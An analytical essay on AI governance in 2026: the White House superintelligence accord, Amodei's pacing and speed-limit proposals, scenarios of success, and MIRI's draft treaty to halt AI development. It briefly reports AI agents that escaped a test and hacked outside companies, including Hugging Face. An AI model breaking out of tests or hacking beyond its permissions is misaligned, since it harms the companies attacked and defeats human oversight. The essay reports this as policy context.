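On 29 September, about two weeks after the essay, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Several others, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing.

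The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the companies' promise of four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and send the reports to a committee of independent directors. The signatories will also meet regularly to update their standards, and they accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law.

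The accord therefore has a more definite mechanism than the Statement but a smaller purpose. Its signatories promise nothing about the speed of development and do not say at what point the danger would be over. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and “police yourselves”.

An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a laboratory with weak controls that work as designed would pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that there is no common auditor or single testing method, so two laboratories with the same fault could get different results.

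The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes heavy regulation, viewed the accord more favorably. Its *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised companies' freedom to choose their auditors and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, might punish companies that break public promises. Such penalties could make the accord enforceable, though they would usually come after the harm. Cato also complained that the accord leaves unclear when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene.

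### What had changed by the end of November

On 30 November Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that was much closer to a bill. It proposed a law built on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that regulators could block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if the risk was unacceptable, and that a qualified agency would set capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond these thresholds unless its safety had improved to match. Amodei did not suggest values for the thresholds.

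Under the speed limit, the most exact part, a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. If each model helps to build its successor, every round must last at least as long as the wait, however fast the research becomes. That allows at most 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

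The rule limits how often AI can improve itself but not how much it improves each time, so four very large jumps would be legal unless an agency extended the wait. It would also do little to slow today's pace if a new generation already takes months to build. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor, which is fair in that the rule matters most when self-improvement is about to run out of control.

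Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. Diario TI reported that Amodei presented these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Six weeks is about a ninth of the shorter delay he had hoped for in September. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had kept releasing frontier models, including two from Anthropic that month. According to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four since mid-October.

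Embedded evaluators, the only step that began immediately, are now in place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but judged that the companies had not given evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that required risk reports would constrain companies. Anthropic had already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy, and he expected less careful companies to exploit a law's wording more freely.

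The sequel also directly answered people who want a halt. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely or how he would notice that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also wanted to know whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. That is a good question because the answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause itself or only to the means of achieving one. Anthropic's promise to stop would also be more credible if it specified what would trigger it, especially since the company weakened an earlier promise of this kind in February.

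Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, attacked the proposal from the other side. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules only rich laboratories can satisfy would protect those laboratories from competition. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the second complaint. The first complaint raises the question of who controls whoever has the power to stop AI, which Yudkowsky's example of melting all GPUs also left open.

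There was less progress between governments. Amodei applauded the White House in a footnote for steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline lets each side report an accident, but it does not slow anyone's AI development and is not one of the verification tools the employees wanted.

In November six governments and ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

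Amodei's essay now has part of a mechanism, consisting of working evaluators and a draft speed limit that binds only his own company. A trade regulator may decide to enforce the accord. Fist and Khan proposed a mechanism for the employees' letter. The Statement still has none of its own. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A show what rules for a halt or a slowdown might look like, but signing the Statement does not commit anyone to either.

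### Why calls stay vague

Many supporters of these texts would say that a petition isn't supposed to be a plan. In the discussion under *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, one commenter compared the process to how scientific bodies write position statements. The members don't agree about everything, so they revise the wording until no one has a major objection. The commenter thought the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk was probably written this way.

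The organisers of the Statement wanted to create *common knowledge* of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An official who privately favours a ban may keep quiet because she thinks she is alone, but she can see from 50,000 signatures that others agree with her. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* applies this to Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who had all said that they would slow down if they could or wished for more time. If enough people openly support a ban, company heads can less easily dismiss coordination as something that will never happen.

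This is a good defence of publishing a vague call, and the employees' letter supports it, because others wrote detailed proposals soon afterwards. But people who sign a vague call don't necessarily support the details. Suppose a bill adds inspections of data centres, limits on chips, criminal penalties for researchers and sanctions against countries that refuse, and each clause loses a fifth of the remaining supporters. Of 50,000 people, about 20,500 would be left. These numbers are invented, but Ball's remark about signing implies this kind of loss, and opponents of the bill would discover it at the worst time for the organisers. Until then, the organisers can't tell which clause would lose them the most supporters, since they have asked nobody.

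Another problem is that people mean different things by "pace". The employees used it for a capacity to slow automated research, and Amodei for slowing the growth of capabilities. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk did not expect research to slow, but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents escaped from a test. Amodei and Musk then both signed an accord that set no limit on speed.

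In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using vague language in earlier statements of this kind to please opposing audiences without making commitments. The charge no longer fits Amodei very well, since he has delayed a model and let evaluators in, but a word like "pace" does allow a company to please both sides without committing to anything.

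The Statement's vagueness is less harmful than that of "pace". Its signatories specify the result but not the means, so anyone can check whether a later bill would prohibit superintelligence until the conditions hold. Nobody can check a bill against "pace", because a delay of two weeks and a delay of ten years both qualify. People who call for pacing could be more definite without losing many signatures. The employees, for instance, could have asked for their tools by July 2027, and few of them would probably have refused to sign over a date.

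## Attempts to write down what success would look like

People can sign a call for a ban or a slower pace without first deciding what success would look like. Some writers have instead started by describing a world in which AI has gone well and asking what must have happened for it to come about.

*What does success look like*, a post on LessWrong, argues that failure is much easier to describe than success. Anyone can justify work on cybersecurity with a story about thieves who steal an AI, but someone who describes success has to take a position on what is good for people, which is easy to criticize. Still, humanity has to avoid every path to failure and needs only one path to success, so the post predicts that if things go well, it will probably be because somebody had an actual plan and others followed it.

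People who work on AI safety disagree about what success would look like. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* sorts them by whether they hope for AIs that help humans, AIs that act on their own, enhanced human brains, or a world that never builds the technology.

### Six stories from 2022

*What success looks like* (2022), by Hobbhahn, Räuker, Mühlhäuser and colleagues, sketches six stories in which *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, arrives without catastrophe. It came out on the Effective Altruism Forum in the same month as *AGI Ruin*.

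| Story | What has to happen | What ends or holds down the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple method nearly always works, and researchers understand the exceptions | AIs have no strong tendency to seek influence |
| Many measures work together | Governments make safety a priority, and companies test and monitor every system | At least one safeguard catches each failure, indefinitely |
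| Accident and regulation | A trading AI crashes the markets, and governments respond with strict rules | Vetting slows AI while researchers work on alignment |
| Alignment by chance | The first transformative AI happens to follow its operators' intentions | The operators use it to find alignment methods, which others adopt |
| US–China cooperation | The great powers agree to prevent hasty or secret development | Inspections and restrictions last until an international project builds an aligned AI |
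| An Apollo project | One government gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety | Other countries stop in return for access to its technology, and refusing costs them dearly |

The post doesn't describe any of the six scenarios as likely. Two of them depend on luck, so nobody could carry them out as plans. Even those two would leave work to do. A reader pointed out that bad people might build the first aligned AI, or well-meaning people who have no idea what to do with it. The authors accepted the criticism and said they had left such problems out to keep the post short.

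The accident story, which is modelled on nuclear power, has since been tested on a small scale. A reader doubted that an accident would produce sensible rules. Other states might just blame the country responsible and fix the particular weakness, and any new rules would probably govern how companies use AI rather than how they develop it. After OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies in July 2026, the main American response by the end of September was a voluntary accord that set no limit on development. That supports the reader's doubt, although the hack was a far smaller shock than the accident in the story, which eliminates hundreds of millions of jobs.

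The story of US–China cooperation comes closest to answering all three questions. The mechanism is a set of agreements enforced by inspectors, as with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the end state is an aligned AI built by an international project. The inspectors' findings could serve as a success criterion while the restrictions last. The politics is mostly assumed, though. Awareness of the danger "increases strongly" in the 2020s, partly because of lethal AI failures, and the great powers then reach an agreement. The paper acknowledges that this works only if all the relevant powers are highly willing to cooperate.

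In the Apollo story, other countries agree because the leader can reward and punish them. But the story needs a lead that everyone can see, and its writers doubted that anyone would get so far ahead or that others could judge the lead accurately.

Another reader asked how stable success would be in these worlds. One author expected a mixture of approaches that never feels fully safe, like nuclear weapons today "but on steroids", in which most actors follow some rules but a small disturbance could still blow everything up. The author could not see a realistic scenario that felt more stable than the present nuclear one. Real stability would probably require either very tough governance, such as preventing all but one actor from reaching AGI, or enough trust among the main actors to build it jointly.

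The authors also considered another story but left it out because it might give the effective altruism community a bad reputation. Judging from the surrounding comments, the story was apparently about a pivotal act. The omission is a good example of the habit Bensinger complained about, of asking which opinions are respectable. One commenter thought it tragic that people so rarely discuss pivotal acts and processes that don't sound frightening.

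### Theories of victory

*AI governance needs a theory of victory* (2024), from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, set a stricter standard. A *theory of victory* combines an *endgame*, the state one wants to reach, with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame has to provide *existential security*, in which the risk from AI is negligible either indefinitely or for long enough that humanity can plan its future carefully. It also has to leave humanity free to change course later. The strategy has to be plausible and actionable, which rules out relying on luck. The theory should also work whether AI arrives soon or late and whether alignment is easy or hard.

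The group required the risk to be negligible because any steady risk adds up. Their earlier post, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, gives the example of a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, which comes to about 63% over a century. So the uneasy balance that Hobbhahn's co-author expected would not count as victory by their standard.

The group's figure is less strict than it sounds. They want the expected time before failure to be several hundreds or thousands of years. If it is 500 years and the risk is constant, the annual risk is 0.2%, and the risk over the first century is still about 18%. It would also be hard to observe whether a regime meets the standard. The probability of a century without catastrophe is 82% at an annual risk of 0.2%, and still 37% at 1%. Such a century would therefore be weak evidence that the regime was safe, so the standard is a goal but not a usable test of success.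 A usable test would have to measure something else, such as how many clusters of chips the inspectors can't account for.

Convergence Analysis used the example of nuclear weapons to show that two theories can share an endgame but differ in strategy. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted a single international authority to hold all atomic bombs, and suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly to impose this. He thought that if this took one or two wars, they would be brief. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but by agreement. He argued that even an easy victory over the Soviet Union would leave Western Europe in ruins and its conquerors policing Soviet territory for generations. Russell had specified who should act, how, and by when, since the monopoly would end once another country built the bomb, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. His proposal was about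 as specific as a pivotal act can be, which is why Einstein could reject it.

For AI, the group compared three theories. The first is a worldwide moratorium beyond some threshold. They considered it plausible and clear about what to do, but thought it would need unprecedented coordination and international institutions that control access to compute. They didn't explain how governments would come to create those institutions.

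In the second theory, an "AI Leviathan" enforces the moratorium. This would be a well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, set up by either the first developer of transformative AI or several countries together. The group called this theory "clearly underspecified" because it leaves open who would build the Leviathan, when it would receive its powers and whose interests it would serve. They also feared that people could not correct a mistake in its design.

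One proposed rule is that the Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to pursue harmful goals than a moratorium is to succeed. That seems to be the wrong comparison. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of harmful goals and a moratorium has a 10% chance of success. The rule rejects the Leviathan, even though its chance of working could be as high as 70%. If both failures are equally bad, the Leviathan is the worse choice only when the AI is more likely to have harmful goals than the moratorium is to fail. The objectors' estimates can still meet that condition. For example, if the AI has a 95% chance of harmful goals, even a moratorium with a 10% chance of success is the better choice.

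The third theory is *defensive acceleration*, in which governments fund and favour technologies that protect people, so that defence stays ahead of attack. The group thought this might work better alongside a moratorium than alone. Slowing offensive technologies would also require international agreement, and people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. The group didn't choose among the three theories, but urged everyone in AI governance to state which one they were pursuing.

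### Regulation in place of a pivotal act

In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* (2023), Otto Barten accepted Yudkowsky's premise that one safe AI doesn't help if somebody else can build an unsafe one. He saw three possible solutions: an aligned AI performs a pivotal act, regulation permanently limits access to advanced AI, or aligned AIs turn out to be able to defend the world against unaligned ones. The leading companies apparently weren't planning a pivotal act, so he concluded that aligning their systems might create a lot of value but would not reduce existential risk.

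Barten then argued that the companies' own proposals lead to a halt. The companies want regulation that keeps powerful AI away from nearly everyone except themselves. A regime that can do this can also keep powerful AI from the companies, which amounts to a pause. If governments can sustain the pause, they have solved the problem without solving alignment.

This argument is strong on enforcement but weaker on politics. Inspectors who can find a secret data centre can also find a well-known one. But the leading companies, and perhaps the governments that host them, support rules that exclude only newcomers, and both would oppose a rule that also covered the leaders. Barten was optimistic because public awareness of the risk was growing. He described an end state and what the regulation must achieve, but not which governments would begin or what would get the others to join.

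One reader objected that a regime able to prevent unauthorised AI forever would have to be more stable than any state in history, and that its rulers could use its surveillance against dissidents. Barten replied that people would keep their democracies and freedom of expression, and that only some industries and researchers would lose out. He added that he would welcome an AGI that its developers had shown to be safe. The reader still couldn't see what institution could prevent unauthorised AI but be unable to target dissidents.

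Another commenter rejected Barten's premise, arguing that an aligned AI that can run industry and security forces could build up such a lead in resources that no later AI would catch up. The commenter expected physical barriers and sterilisation to stop engineered plagues, and millions of interceptors to stop missiles. The commenter also thought doubt about misalignment was the biggest obstacle to a ban, so research that demonstrates the danger might do more than anything else to move governments. Barten disagreed, because in his experience the public easily believes that AI doesn't share its interests but has trouble believing that AI will soon be powerful enough to take over.

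In 2025 Otto (apparently Barten) and SammyDMartin examined the defensive route in more detail in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They pointed out that a defending AI has to obey the law while an attacker doesn't, and that an attacker may need to win in only one area, such as biology or computer networks. They favoured many overlapping defences, but concluded that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain and that the threat might remain even if somebody solves alignment.

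### A collective plan under questioning

The most direct test of whether a supporter of the collective route can describe it came in October 2022, in the comments on Nate Soares's *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected pivotal acts and described safety as an ongoing process with many layers. Bensinger answered that an act that put a lasting stop to the spread of AGI would also start an ongoing process, and asked what humanity should do instead. To make the question harder, he supposed that anyone could one day train a world-destroying AGI on a home computer.

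The commenter answered that governments and companies would have much stronger AI than individuals, so they could contain a home-made AGI by denying it resources and exposing its plans. To get there, researchers would solve the technical problems and then convince influential people in machine learning and policy that the solutions are necessary. Those people would build aligned systems and use compute controls and monitoring to make others comply. The commenter called convincing the heads of companies such as Google and Facebook “a tall order but not impossible”. As evidence that governments can be competent, the commenter cited nuclear non-proliferation and American export controls on chips, but admitted that gain-of-function research was a strong counterexample.

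This sketch specifies actors, an order of steps and a fallback, which makes it a plan, though a thin one. The plan's end state depends on the strong being able to contain the weak, which Barten and his co-author later found uncertain. The fallback is that the commenter would be much more open to a dramatic pivotal act if he or she turned out to be wrong and a laboratory was close to inventing a single AGI that could destroy the world. That would be too late, because nobody can prepare a pivotal act in the months after learning that one is needed.

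In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace, so the step the commenter described as a tall order has partly happened. But persuading them did not end the competition between their companies.

### Newer accounts

More recent accounts are more open about their gaps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI's Technical Governance Team, complains that earlier scenarios were often vague, and asks what each of its own scenarios requires and what a successful end would be. The four scenarios are a worldwide halt, an American national project that races to superintelligence, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

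They preferred the halt but listed "Not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They acknowledged that there was too little political will for it and largely left open how AI development would resume afterwards, perhaps through one international project like the physics laboratory CERN. For now, they asked governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI if they ever decide to. This is easier to support than a halt, because someone who doubts that AI will escape human control may still want to be able to stop a terrorist's AI project.

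The sabotage scenario is an odd collective route because it needs no agreement. Each country has to see what its rival is building and be able to disable it before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Security therefore has to keep terrorists out but still let enemy governments in. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compared nine visions in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* and found better cybersecurity at AI companies desirable in almost all of them. Mutual sabotage complicates that finding, since its supporters might not want security to get too good.

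*Gradual paths to collective flourishing* (2026), by Nora Ammann and the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, is the fullest account of success without a decisive step. They expected neither a sudden jump in AI nor one dominant actor for at least a few more years. They proposed that people and AIs form coalitions held together by deals that leave nobody worse off. Such deals often fail because finding partners, settling terms and checking that everyone keeps their word costs too much. AI negotiators, tamper-proof sensors and secure hardware would lower those costs, and the coalition could spend its gains on defences against plagues and cyberattacks until attacking it was no longer worthwhile.

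They called this an early draft and "obviously not" a full plan, and said that an actor with a decisive advantage over everyone else would defeat it. They also conceded that it may not help much if AI takes off quickly, and that there may be little anyone can do if attackers have the upper hand. Yudkowsky expects exactly those conditions. Their account also assumes that present methods can produce powerful AIs that are essentially aligned, so for anyone who rejects that assumption, it skips the hard part. *What Success Might Look Like* goes further, describing a society full of obedient AIs under human-set rules while assuming that the necessary solutions already exist.

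### Why governments would agree

Most of these accounts assume that political agreement has already happened or that growing awareness will bring it about. The exceptions are the Apollo story, in which the leader pays others to stop, and the commenter who planned to persuade company heads. Some recent work starts from what governments already want. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons against it. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about surviving, a race raises both the risk of losing control of the AI and the risk of war between great powers, since a rival that expects to lose everything has a motive to attack first.

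*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on a game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues (2026), makes the related claim that under certain conditions a country would choose a moratorium out of self-interest. In an invented example, a government values winning the race at 1, losing it at −1, a halt by both sides at 0 and a catastrophe at −9. It believes that a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, whether one country races or both do, and that if both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. If its rival halts, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 and halting is worth 0, so it halts too. If its rival races, racing is worth −1.8 and halting −2.6, so it races.

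Each country in this example wants to stop if it is sure that the other has stopped. When a government puts the chance of catastrophe below 10%, it prefers to race whatever its rival does, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. A moratorium between self-interested states therefore requires each government to believe the danger is fairly large and to have a way to check that the other has stopped. MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A set out detailed rules for these checks.

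## MIRI's draft treaty for a halt

For years people at MIRI had asked supporters of collective routes to be specific. In November 2025 four members of its Technical Governance Team published their own draft agreement, under which the United States, China and as many other countries as possible would stop developing more capable AI. It has fifteen articles, including numerical limits and rules for attacking data centres that violate them.

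### From *TIME* to a legal text

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky mentioned a worldwide halt only as an exception to his argument, and thought nobody was close to achieving one. Less than a year later, in 2023, he called for one in *TIME* magazine. He was responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a six-month pause, and he wrote that nobody would solve the problem in six months. It had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, he wrote, and learning to make a superhuman intelligence safe, meaning only that it would not kill literally everyone, could easily take half as long.

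Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the big GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute anyone may use to train an AI, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should be willing to bomb it, even at some risk of nuclear war. He was as frank about force in the article as he had asked Critch to be, but he didn't specify who would run the moratorium or decide when it could end.

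An earlier draft from outside MIRI, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on AI development above a set amount of compute and remarked on how few concrete drafts existed. MIRI developed its own text during 2025. In August, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher presented a plan in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) for an international body that would ban large training runs, and admitted that verification would be hard. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* then carried *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers warned that they were not policymakers or well versed in international law.

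*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) replaced the earlier draft's strong international authority with a smaller coordinating body and left most of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence services. In July 2026 they published a version under the same title in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). They still wrote that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

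### Training, chips and research

The draft treaty starts with the United States and China because a halt by only one of them would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Under the draft, the two countries form an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus and which other powerful states may join later. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body with its own director-general keeps the registers, sends inspectors and updates the technical limits. Any Council member can veto the Body's decisions.

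The draft treaty limits training by FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations a computer performs during a training run. It bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training below 10²² FLOP is unrestricted. The technical body can permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

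Companies have already trained models that exceed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. People could keep using such models, which is the biggest difference from the *TIME* article. The drafters would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute and set the number low.

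To prevent secret training, the draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip made for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. One reader thought the limit a bit too low and suggested about 64 chips, assuming that algorithms might become ten times more efficient over 50 years. One of the drafters replied that the lower training limit accounted for most of the difference between them. The reader's assumed gain was also much slower than the historical trend the paper cites, which is threefold every year, or about tenfold in two years.

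Each country has 120 days to register its clusters, with the location, type and serial numbers of the chips, and must update the register every 90 days. It gives 14 days' notice before moving any chips. An appendix to the paper has a slower timetable for finding them:

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to complete a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found every larger cluster |
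|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The detection timetable is fast enough for the cluster sizes in the table, but not for sizes between them. A hidden cluster of 900 chips could finish a prohibited run in 13 days, and the authorities might not find it until day 100. One such run would not be a disaster, because companies have already trained larger models. Repeated runs would be worse. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

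New chips are easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. There they would use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun samples of the work to check that the operator had declared it truthfully. They could also require slow cables between the chips, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify.

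The limits on research are the most controversial part. The draft restricts better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. These limits are meant to stop the threefold gain. If it continued, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two in two years, and to a fifth of one in four years, about the power of a good home computer. The drafters don't want governments to monitor home computers and doubt that governments could.

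Enforcing a ban on research would require monitoring people. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, and inspectors could interview many of them. But tens of millions of people may have some technical knowledge of AI, and a small group working on a new kind of AI with ordinary hardware would be very hard to find. One reader summarised this part of the treaty as a committee that decides what counts as dangerous research and then bans it. One of the drafters acknowledged that they did not yet have good answers about the details.

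### Violations, withdrawal and revision

A government that suspects another of a violation may demand an explanation within five days. It can then ask for a *challenge inspection*, which requires the suspected site to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the Council confirms a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, or call for sanctions. People who report violations get protection and, if they need it, asylum.

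Article XII covers what happens if all this fails. A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb it. Except in an emergency, the state must try other measures first. It must also state its reasons publicly, limit harm to civilians, stop when the threat is over and take no territory. The article also applies to countries outside the agreement.

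The procedure works better against third countries than against the two that matter most, the United States and China. Challenge inspections and the Council's findings both need consensus, so as long as these two are the only members, each can veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding against it. A veto would look very suspicious, and each country would still have its own spies and satellites, and everything the technical body knows. But if either found a violation, the remaining response would be Article XII, which a state can use without the Council's prior approval, and which in this case would mean sabotaging or bombing a nuclear power. The drafters think stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, which may be true for small states.

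The agreement has no expiry date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or destroy its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries may still attack it after it leaves if it works on superintelligence. Because North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions, the drafters also mention stronger measures that they did not adopt, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

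The Council can amend any article by consensus. The other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Each of the two great powers can therefore block changes to the rules, even when algorithms improve and the limits need tightening. The director-general can tighten the limits alone in an emergency, but only for thirty days.

### The three questions

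The draft explains its mechanism far better than any earlier case does. Its articles specify who inspects what, how often and on whose authority. The two large gaps are the research ban and the question of why governments would sign.

The draft treaty also has good tests of whether the halt is holding. An undeclared cluster or an oversized training run would show that somebody had broken the rules. The technical body may test models trained legally with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models became much more capable from one year to the next without using more compute, algorithms would be improving despite the ban. Governments could then lower the limits before anyone built anything lethal. Bensinger asked MacAskill for this kind of early sign.

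The draft is weakest on how the halt would end, which none of its fifteen articles describes. The explanatory text suggests conditions that "may include" an alignment field with a record, over years, of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls against misuse, and one cautious AI project under global monitoring. In the appendix on how the agreement might develop, the world solves the remaining problems in stage five and builds superintelligence safely in stage six. Most of the paper covers stage four, the agreement itself.

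The conditions are sensible, but the first is hard to meet. Researchers could build their record only on AIs that the halt allows, and somebody would have to judge whether that record holds for the first superintelligence. Whoever melted the GPUs would face the same problem. The treaty at least specifies that two governments decide, but they could lift the halt together over everyone else's objections.

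In June 2026, other researchers proposed instead a restriction that would last for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out the conditions under which development could continue safely. This makes someone responsible for writing the exit conditions and sets a deadline. It has the opposite weakness, because the period may run out before governments have solved anything.

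### Why slower might be safer

The writer Ben Landau-Taylor says that people who want to slow AI down can't explain why slower means safer. He makes an exception for Yudkowsky, who wants to wait until people have become more intelligent and could solve problems that today's researchers can't.

The charge is strong. If AI companies do in 2040 exactly what they would have done in 2030, the delay gives people ten more years of life, which is worth a lot, but it doesn't improve the outcome. A reader of the *TIME* article raised a similar objection in 2023. The reader knew of no good engineering without feedback from failures, and asked what anyone would learn during a 30-year pause in which they couldn't build the systems they wanted to understand. The reader also estimated that if only advanced AI could cure ageing, a pause that long would lead to between 1.9 and 3.8 billion avoidable deaths.

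MIRI answers that the agreement "buys the world breathing room" for coordination, for protecting critical infrastructure, and for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. These are things people could do with the time, but MIRI doesn't show that they would do them or that the work would succeed. Scher and colleagues make a better argument, based on uncertainty. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is, and that governments can end a long halt early more easily than they can extend a short one after companies have started racing again. They also point out that a halt gives governments time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, and laws on these could improve without anyone building a stronger AI.

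There are reasons to think slower is safer, at least for problems that depend on institutions. For alignment, whether slower is safer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from weaker systems. MIRI thinks the field lacks a deep theory of minds, and developing one may require years of thought more than powerful AIs. A supporter of Plan A who had read the draft thought time was only one input, since research also goes faster with clever AI assistants, plenty of compute and more money. This person thought the ban would greatly harm alignment research by taking away the AI assistants and the compute.

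Yudkowsky's exception answers the charge because it specifies what would be different at the end of the wait. Enhancement could mean genetic selection or the emulated researchers Bensinger suggested. But it also leaves a step unspecified. Clinics can already choose among embryos, but one commenter on the *TIME* article estimated that this gains only a couple of IQ points, so somebody would first have to invent a stronger method. The children would then need about 25 years to become researchers. The draft agreement doesn't provide for any of this or include enhancement among its conditions for lifting the halt.

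### Holding a risk down and ending it

The longer a treaty has to last, the more likely it is to break down. If this one had a 2% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving n years would be 0.98ⁿ, which is about 67% for 20 years and 36% for 50. It would have about a 60% chance of lasting the 25 years that a generation of enhanced researchers needs to grow up. If the halt had no way to end well, the treaty would eventually fail however well people ran it, so it would reduce the risk without ending it.

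If researchers also have a 5% chance each year of finishing the work that makes superintelligence safe, they would finish before the treaty broke down in roughly 70% of cases. With a 1% chance each year, they would finish first in only about a third. These numbers are invented, but they show that doubling the researchers' yearly chance of finishing helps as much as halving the treaty's yearly chance of breakdown. Either change raises the 70% to about 83%.

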